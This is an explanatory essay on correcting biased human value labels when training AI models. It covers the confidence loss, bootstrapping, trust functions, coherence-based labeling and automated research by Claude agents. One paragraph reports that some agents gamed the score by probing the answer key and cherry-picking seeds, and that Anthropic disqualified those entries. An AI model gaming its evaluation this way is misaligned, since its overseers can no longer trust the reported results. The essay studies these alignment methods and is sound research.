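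This avoids treating an answer of 0.51 like one of 0.99, and it did better than the confidence loss in all six comparisons. But the estimate needs correct answers to some questions. For a value predictor, those would have to be considered judgments, and an estimate trained on factual questions might be little help in judging when a model's moral answers are reliable.

### Results on people's preferences

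Preference data is closer to values than science questions are. In one test by Yao, Yang and colleagues, small GPT-2 models learned which of two chatbot responses people considered less harmful. Adding the confidence loss modestly improved the students.

A larger test showed no overall benefit from the confidence loss. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters from two model families on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On new examples from the same dataset, the confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning in six of the 12 combinations of model family and dataset, and worse in six. On average, students finished 1.56 percentage points below the strong ceiling with the loss and 1.01 points below it without. On the other datasets that covered the same quality (helpfulness or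 harmlessness), the averages were almost equal, at 6.27 points below the ceiling with the loss and 6.37 without.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. A Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset did 2.1 points worse than its supervisor on new HelpSteer3 examples when it used the confidence loss, and 1.7 points better without it. On another helpfulness dataset, the same student beat its supervisor by 8.1 points with the loss and by only 1.5 without. In this case, the loss may have helped the student learn a general idea of helpfulness rather than the peculiarities of one group of labels, as a value predictor needs to do. But a Qwen student trained on the same data did worse on the second dataset with the loss than without it, so the benefit doesn't seem dependable.

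Neither test shows what the loss does to a bias in human judgment, because people's recorded choices again served as the correct answers.

### The student must start closer to the considered answer

The loss would help with value labels only if people who reflect well would agree with the student more often than with the labels when the two conflict. Suppose the student initially disagrees with the raters' majority on 100 of 1,000 questions. If the raters would side with the student on 70 of them after reflection, protecting its answers gives 70 right answers, while copying the labels gives 30. If they would side with it on only 30, protecting its answers gives 30 right answers and copying the labels gives 70. The student's accuracy on the other 900 questions doesn't affect this comparison.

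A commenter on the forum post by Burns and colleagues compared the loss to a pupil who thinks "I know what you're doing" and takes the teacher to mean the nearest familiar idea. The commenter doubted how far the comparison holds, but it does illustrate the risk that the nearest familiar idea may not be the right one.

Burns and colleagues cite theoretical work in which self-training, where a model learns from its own answers, reduces a supervisor's bias. One of these papers, *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), studies a classifier that partly relies on a misleading feature. Training it to give more confident answers removes this reliance if the classifier starts out fairly accurate and the data meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the same training can increase the reliance by reinforcing biases the classifier already has. In the foreign-name example,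 a student that mostly judges the lie itself could lose a slight prejudice, while one that relies heavily on the name could become more prejudiced.

A related method has worked on images. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* gives the example of telling cows from camels, which a model can get wrong if it relies on pasture and desert backgrounds. The researchers trained a student on weak labels, then retrained it on only the examples where it was most confident, without needing to tell it which examples had unusual backgrounds. The second round consistently improved results when the share of unusual examples differed greatly between the supervisor's training data and the student's. In the paper's theory, the strong student can partly separate the animal from its background. A value predictor would similarly have to separate what someone did from who did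 it.

Trusting the student can also keep it from learning some of what it was supposed to learn. In an experiment from *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), researchers tried to use a weak teacher to teach GPT-4o mini a style without making its answers less accurate. They couldn't change this closed model's loss function, so they imitated the confidence loss by pairing each of the teacher's answers with one from the strong model. The student became more accurate but learned less of the style.

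People's labels likewise contain information about values that a model may not have. Suppose a developer collects labels from people in India, 80% of whom say it is wrong to eat with the left hand and would still say so after reflection. A student with mostly American ideas about manners might start at 0.3. Its target would be 0.4, so it would keep disagreeing, like the student that resisted the prejudice against foreign names. The loss cannot distinguish a bias from a settled view that the student does not share.

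### Half of moral verdicts need not be "yes"

The balanced threshold suited the OpenAI tasks, but Burns and colleagues report negative results with losses of this kind, both when the data was very unbalanced and when they left out the balancing.

Moral judgments may not be balanced in this way. Suppose a batch asks whether each of 32 everyday actions is wrong, and only 4 of them are. The threshold is still set so that 16 actions get h = 1, and at least 12 of those are harmless. If the raters give one of these harmless actions a 0.1 probability of being wrong, its target is 0.55 with α = 0.5, and about 0.78 with α = 0.75. The student would learn to judge harmless actions wrong even when neither it nor the raters had objected to them.

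For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend calculating the expected share of "yes" answers from the weak labels. That would prevent the worst mistakes, but it would also preserve any bias in the overall share. If raters advise against acting in 60% of dilemmas but would do so in only 45% after reflection, a threshold based on their labels would still make the student advise against acting in 60%, though the loss could change which dilemmas those are.

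Reversed questions are an exception. If every batch contains both "should you leave the call to help?" and "should you stay on the call instead?", a consistent person answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair. Half the answers should then be "yes" whatever people value, and the balanced threshold could help correct a tendency to say "no" to everything. It would not correct a preference for inaction, because someone who always stays on the call also answers "yes" half the time.

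### Rounding erases disagreement

Each question in the OpenAI tasks had one correct answer, so a weak label of 0.6 meant that the supervisor was unsure, and rounding could bring the student closer to the truth. A value label of 0.6 may instead mean that 60% of people hold one settled view and 40% hold another, in which case a student that predicts 0.6 is already right.

The confidence loss gives this student a target of 0.8 when α = 0.5 and 0.9 when α = 0.75. The student would then represent a 40% minority as 20% or 10%. If it had started at 0.45, its target would be 0.3 or 0.15, and it would represent the minority view as the majority view. The two possible targets for a given label differ by α, so a tiny difference in the student's starting prediction near the threshold can decide which group it appears to represent.

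Leike's proposal to give the model each person's background would reduce the problem, because an individual's view on a question is more often a clear yes or no. But the model would still have to guess that view from the background. If 60% of people with a certain background oppose something, the confidence loss would push the prediction for each of them to 80% or 90%, which turns a weak tendency into a stereotype. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement could train with plain cross-entropy, which wouldn't push a correct prediction of 0.6 higher, or apply the confidence loss only to questions on which reflective people would nearly all agree, though quick labels alone can't identify those questions.

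### Biases the loss might correct

A student is most likely to start closer to the considered answer when its pretraining text contains a lot of criticism of the raters' bias:

| Bias in the labels | Where the student probably starts | Likely effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A widely condemned prejudice, such as one against foreign names | Often on the fair side | Less copying |
| Misjudged numbers, such as the risk from a vaccine | On the right side, if it handles numbers better than hurried raters | Less copying |
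| Omission bias | Depends on the version of the model | Less copying or a stronger bias |
| Wording and order effects | On different sides in different wordings | Larger differences between wordings |
| A bias that most writers share and few have criticized | On the raters' side | A stronger bias |

The first row is the most promising, though even there the student has to keep its fair answer through the warm-up. For omission bias, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed a strong preference for inaction, but the pretrained version did not. A developer who used the chatbot as the student could end up with a value predictor more biased than its raters, so a model that has only been pretrained seems safer.

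The confidence loss is poorly suited to wording effects because it treats each wording as a separate question. Suppose the labels for two wordings are both 0.5, and the student answers 0.4 to one and 0.6 to the other. With α = 0.5, the targets become 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points between the answers to 50 between the targets. Averaging the student's answers over both wordings before rounding would avoid this, but the developer would have to know which questions are wordings of the same question.

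The last row matters most for moral progress, which the confidence loss hinders in that case. If the raters and nearly everyone who wrote the pretraining text made the same mistake, the student's own answer isn't an independent check on the raters, and rounding it makes the mistake look more certain.

A developer can check which row applies. EleutherAI concludes from its mixed results that how a student has generalized must be verified with answers more reliable than ordinary human labels. For the confidence loss, this check can be fairly cheap because it needs considered judgments only on questions where the student and the raters favor opposite answers. At the rates assumed earlier, 100 such questions would cost about $4,000. That would be enough to distinguish a student whose answers people agree with 70% of the time, after careful thought, from one whose answers they agree with half the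 time. Separate results for each kind of bias would need more questions, since a student could be right about foreign names and wrong about omissions.

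## Other ways to get past biased labels

The confidence loss can correct only biases that the student doesn't share. Other methods try to correct biases using intermediate models, unlabeled text, the consistency of a model's answers or a small set of better labels. Each relies on its source more than on the raters' labels, and it will remove a bias only if that source has less of the bias than the raters do.

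### Training through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several small ones. The supervisor's labels train a slightly more capable model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on. The OpenAI researchers tried this on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the student's size, whereas it had leveled off with direct training. In preliminary tests, the method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

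The extra information comes from what the intermediate models learned in pretraining. Small steps in model size suited chess because students there recovered much more of the performance gap when their supervisor was close to them in size. On the other tasks, a larger difference in size did not reduce the share of the gap recovered (PGR), so there was less to gain from small steps.

If people were the supervisors, the chain would have to start with a fairly small model, and in the OpenAI experiments smaller students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes. Suppose each model in the chain keeps 90% of the penalty for foreign names in its labels. After three steps, 73% of the penalty would remain. If the penalty is so easy to learn that every model keeps all of it, the extra steps remove nothing.

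### Extra training on the text of the task

A different method worked better for reward modeling. Before training students on the weak labels, the OpenAI researchers trained them to predict the text of the ChatGPT comparison data, including the responses people had rated worst. This text didn't show which responses people preferred, but it made the task more familiar to the students. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the strong ceiling model got the same extra training. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify, PGR reached between 30% and 40%.

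This method relies on the text, which may have helped the students. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the students saw examples of better work than their supervisor could produce.

A developer of a value predictor could choose its training text deliberately. Transcripts of citizens' assemblies or letters from people who changed their minds might make considered judgments more prominent in the model. Quick comments on an online forum might make them less prominent and the raters' habits even easier to copy.

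### Learning when to trust a label

The selective method in the previous section estimated whether the student could judge a question correctly. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, estimate instead whether the supervisor's label is correct:

1. A small model, the supervisor, answers questions whose correct answers the researchers know.
2. A small neural network, the trust function, learns to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right.
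3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the trust function scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The table below gives the accuracy of the largest student in each of three areas. Students in the same row trained on the same number of examples.

| Task | Supervisor | Student, random weak labels | Student, trusted weak labels | Student, correct labels |
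|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition math | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On chess, trusted weak labels did better than the official solutions. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A student trained on the selected puzzles with the official moves instead of the supervisor's still scored 43.6%. Filtering also improved bootstrapping on chess, where a chain of models trained on trusted labels reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% without the filter.

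Dropping examples could help with prejudice too. If a trust function learned that raters are unreliable on stories about liars with foreign names, it would remove most of those stories. The student would then learn from the remaining stories how raters judge lies, and might apply the same standard to everyone.

Like the selective method, a trust function gets its extra information from correct answers to related questions. For a value predictor, those answers would be considered judgments. Trust functions worked on new datasets with the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer also can't read the internal activations of human raters, and would have to rely on clues such as how long they took, how confident they felt and what the story was about.

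Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that automatic selection could amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations and recommend checking whether it suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints. This risk is serious for value labels, because a trust function trained on the majority's considered judgments would treat a minority's settled view as an error and remove it.

### Methods that Claude agents discovered

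*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an attempt to automate the search for better methods. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They had to train a student with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, using labels from a supervisor with half a billion parameters. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

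The methods described in detail differ mainly in what they treat as a sign that a label or answer is right:

| Method | PGR | Sign of a good label or answer |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | The student's internal activations support it, and the verdict stays the same when the two responses swap places |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | The base model finds it likely, after allowing for the supervisor's estimated errors |
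| Overlap Density | 0.75 | The student represents the case as similar to others with the same label |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor is confident |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | The student gets better at predicting it during training |

Several of these signs are good at detecting irregular errors but poor at detecting a shared prejudice. If raters are consistently harsh on liars with foreign names, similar cases will have the same label, the raters may be confident, and the student will quickly get better at predicting their answers. The last three methods in the table could therefore give biased labels more influence than accurate ones.

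The agents' methods also depended on what the student already knew. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Another reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding, because it relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code. A method that relies on a model's initial moral views would likewise be limited by how good those views are.

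The search itself relied on an answer key, because the agents received a PGR score each time they submitted predictions. They could submit as often as they liked, so some tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best, while others changed a single prediction and used the change in score to work out the correct answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test, but even an honest search needs a score to optimize. If that score measured agreement with people's recorded choices, as it did here, agents looking for a better value predictor would find methods that reproduce people's biases more accurately. To avoid this, they would need a score based on considered judgments.

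### Estimating where the supervisor errs

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, corrects labels instead of discarding them. It combines the supervisor's label with the opinion of the base model, which is the student before any fine-tuning:

1. The developer asks the base model which response is better, in several wordings and in both orders. The average answer becomes the starting probability, and the spread of the answers indicates how stable the model's opinion is.
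2. The method estimates how often the supervisor gives each label when it is right and when it is wrong. These rates can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the base model's confidence and whether the two agree.
3. Bayes' rule combines the label with the base model's opinion into a new probability for each answer.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and the method corrects the labels again. It does this twice.

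Suppose raters have labeled a foreigner's lie "serious", although on reflection they would say "not serious". For stories like this one, raters say "serious" 40% of the time when "not serious" is the reflective answer, and 60% of the time when it isn't. If the base model gives "not serious" a probability of 0.7, the corrected probability is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore trains on a target that still favors the reflective answer. If the base model gives that answer only 0.3, the corrected probability is

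(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.22

and the student learns the biased answer. Because the label is such weak evidence, the base model's opinion decides the outcome in both cases.

The result also depends on estimating the error rates well. If the method assumed that raters say "serious" 10% of the time when that label is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right, a base model that starts at 0.7 would end at 0.21.

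Without an answer key, a developer has to infer these rates by comparing the labels with the base model's predictions. For example, the base model might give "serious" a probability of 0.9 for one group of stories and 0.1 for another. If raters say "serious" for 60% of the stories that are serious and 40% of those that aren't, they should say it for 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the first group and 42% of the second. A developer who observes 58% and 42% can work backwards to 60% and 40%.

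This works only if the base model's probabilities are about right. If the base model shares the raters' prejudice, its answers will correlate with their labels, which will make the raters look reliable. The developer might then observe 82% and 18%, and would conclude that raters say "serious" 90% of the time when that label is right and only 10% of the time when it is wrong.

Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about which chatbot responses are more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They explain that the base model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the labels much. In the example above, a base model at 0.5 would end at 0.4, the value the label alone implies.

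The researchers suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, since it had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. They also tried only one of the agents' methods. The trial is therefore weak evidence against label correction in general. It does show that a method can do very well on small models and fail to help when a larger model has no clear opinion on the question. A base model might have stronger opinions about lying than about which of two helpful responses is better, but those opinions wouldn't necessarily be closer to what people would endorse.

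### Labels from internal coherence

A more radical approach does without the raters' labels altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximization, or ICM, which searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense to a pretrained model. Each possible set gets the score

α × (sum of log P(label | question, all other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

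where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The score is high if the model can predict each label from the rest and few labels contradict each other.

For example, the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code" can each be paired with their reverse. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair be false, so labels that favored lying and hacking would contain no contradictions. But based on its idea of harmlessness, the model assigns a higher probability to the labels that favor honesty and correct code.

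There are far too many possible sets of labels to check, so the algorithm starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape a bad start. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

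On a test of common misconceptions, models trained this way scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. On checking math solutions, they scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. They did better than models trained on human labels at predicting which chatbot responses people find more helpful and harmless, scoring 68.0% compared with 65.5%.

In that last comparison, each human label came from one annotator, while each test answer was the majority view of four. Part of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding individual annotators' mistakes. If most annotators shared a bias, the biased answer would have scored as correct on the test.

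The researchers also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. A reward model did the scoring, so this result also measures agreement with an existing standard.

ICM relies on concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model, which is why it failed the test with poems about the sun.

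Moral labels pose a further problem because more than one set of them can be coherent. Suppose there are two sets of 1,000 labels, neither containing contradictions. One set follows a fair rule, and a model can predict each label from the others with an average probability of about 0.80. The other set penalizes foreign names, and the average probability is about 0.85. The algorithm would choose the biased set because its total log-probability is higher by 1,000 × ln(0.85/0.80), or about 61.

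*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer the opinions of different personas, on the assumption that a person's position on one issue limits what they are likely to think about related ones. This may be a good way to fill in a person's missing opinions. But the same search could fill in a bigot's opinions, so coherence alone can't determine whose values, or which version of them, a model should learn.

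### A test on moral judgments

In January 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four open models and samples from the ETHICS tasks and from the everyday judgments used to train Delphi.

On the everyday judgments, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time with every model, more often than chatbots did. On ETHICS, the improvement varied by type of question. With the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons.

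These scores measure agreement with people's labels, so they can't show whether the model was wrong where it disagreed. The test of social bias is more informative, because it has a standard other than the crowdworkers' answers. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same 8,094 statements about human rights and social groups as the Delphi researchers, and counted any denial of a right as an error. Errors fell by more than half:

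| | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 11.97% |
| Chatbots | 9.85% |
| ICM labels | 4.1% |

Errors fell by more than 60% in the categories that improved most, which included race, appearance and socioeconomic status. They fell least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. This may be because writers disagree more openly about the rights of those groups, so the pretraining text supports more than one coherent answer.

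The test's design suits ICM particularly well. If the model labels it true that most groups have a certain right, it can predict that the next group has it too, which favors relabeling the exceptions to match. Coherence therefore helps when a prejudice conflicts with a general principle that the model already applies to nearly everyone. It would help less with a prejudice that itself works like a general principle.

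In this test, Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with models that got no examples but not with models trained on people's judgments, so the result also doesn't show that coherence protects against prejudice better than human labels do. Delphi, which learned from people's judgments, including some chosen to counter prejudice, had an error rate of only 1.3%, so choosing labels carefully may have reduced prejudice more than coherence did.

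### Stress tests of unsupervised methods

A month later, Canavan and colleagues published stress tests of methods without labels. In one test, they mixed math solutions with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims intermediate scores. Every method that lacked correct labels for these questions gave the political claims scores nearly as extreme as those for the math. A value predictor trained on labels from these methods could present one side of a political disagreement as settled.

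Rare harmful examples also caused problems. One task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The score was the probability that a method ranks a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method that relied on this training data scored above 0.75. A method that had learned from labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with the larger of two models. Most everyday actions are harmless, so a search for coherent moral labels could face the same difficulty.

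Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many unsupervised predictors, and adding a few labels for easier questions. Both methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The stress tests replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute, in which a model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide for labeling more, and repeats. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, this method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. The two methods could still fail in different ways, so the stress tests are good but indirect evidence about ICM.

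### Which methods suit which biases

No single source of information is free of every bias, so the choice of method depends on what is wrong with the labels:

| Bias in the labels | Most promising source of a correction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Order and wording effects | The same question in another order or wording | Someone has to decide which versions should get the same answer |
| A prejudice that most writers condemn | The base model's own opinion, or coherence with its general principles | The model may share part of the prejudice |
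| A habit of one group of raters | Raters from other groups | Disagreement doesn't show who is right |
| Omission bias | Considered judgments | For some people it is a settled view |
| A bias that nearly everyone shares | Considered judgments, after people have heard unfamiliar arguments | The bias may survive reflection |

Consistency checks take the least work of these methods because they need no labels. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to lie A being worse than lie B when A comes first, but only 0.4 when B comes first. The average is 0.55, so the order shifts the probability by 15 percentage points in each direction. Averaging cancels this effect because it changes sign when the order changes.

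Suppose instead that a foreigner told lie A, and the model calls it worse with probability 0.8 in either order. The average is still 0.8, so the check doesn't detect a problem. Swapping the two liars' names would expose the prejudice, but the developer would first have to suspect that names matter, and would also be deciding that they shouldn't. That decision is easy to defend for names, but harder to defend for the difference between acting and not acting.

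Passing one consistency check is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether a model's preference for an option grows steadily as the reason for it gets stronger. A model can avoid circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and still fail this test. GLM-4.5 Base met the test's strictest requirement only 10% of the time. The paper also considers whether such models are faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text. If so, a developer who removes a contradiction has to choose which side to keep, and consistency gives no reason to prefer either.

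### Raters with different biases

A developer could collect labels from several groups of raters, hoping that their biases cancel out. Suppose one group rates a lie 1 point more serious when the liar has a foreign name, and another rates it only 0.2 points more serious. Both groups also judge harmful acts half a point too harshly compared with harmful omissions. Averaging their labels reduces the first group's penalty for foreign names from 1 point to 0.6, but leaves the half-point bias against harmful acts unchanged.

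The groups' disagreement shows that they treat names differently, but the error they share cancels out when one group's scores are subtracted from the other's. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors can never identify an error they all share.

Disagreement doesn't show which group to trust either. Li and Cai describe two situations that can't be distinguished using unlabeled data. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one situation, and the reverse in the other. In the names example, most people would side with the group that adds less, but they would be relying on their own moral views, not on a comparison of the scores.

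A group that makes large but erratic mistakes may be a better teacher than a more accurate group with a small, consistent prejudice.

### A small set of considered judgments

Unlike the other methods, considered judgments can supply evidence from outside the raters' quick answers and the model's pretraining. A developer could use them to estimate how answers change with thinking time, train a trust function, or decide how much weight to give each group of raters.

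For choosing weights, a few hundred may be enough. In Li and Cai's analysis of linear students, the extra squared error from choosing imperfect weights is roughly

σ²(m − 1) / n

where m is the number of groups, n is the number of considered judgments, and σ² is the variance of the noise in those judgments. With five groups, 400 judgments and a standard deviation of 2 points, this is 4 × 4 / 400 = 0.04. At ten minutes each and $12 an hour, 400 individual judgments would cost about $800. The cost depends on the number of groups and not on the size of the student, because the developer only has to compare a few possible mixtures.

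Even perfect weights leave the errors that all the groups share. With enough considered judgments, a developer would do better to drop the quick labels and train on the considered ones alone. In the same analysis, the advantage of mixing ends at about

n = σ²(d − m + 1) / s

where d is roughly the number of separate things the student would have to learn from the considered judgments, and s is the squared error that remains with the best mixture. If d is 500 and s is 0.5, this is about 4,000 judgments, or $8,000. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and a language model isn't a linear student, so these figures indicate the trade-off more than the actual budget.

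Checking the labels that a filter keeps takes more care, because the developer needs a reliable verdict on each question. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to set the cutoff using a small number of correct labels. If a share r of n checked labels is wrong, then with 95% confidence the true share for a given cutoff is at most

r + √(ln 20 / 2n)

A developer needs about 600 checks to show that fewer than 10% of the kept labels are wrong, if 5% of the checked labels are wrong. These checks cost about $24,000 if 20 people each spend ten minutes on every question. A strict limit can also discard most of the data. In the researchers' example, a limit of 10% left only 16.1% of the labels.

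Random checks can miss a rare bias. If a bias affects one question in 200, a random sample of 400 will contain two such questions on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. A developer could look for these cases by choosing questions on which the base model contradicts the raters, groups of raters disagree, or a new wording changes the answer. But these methods might all miss a bias that the model and all the raters share. To have a chance of finding it, the developer would also need considered judgments on randomly chosen questions from people who had heard arguments that the original raters had not.
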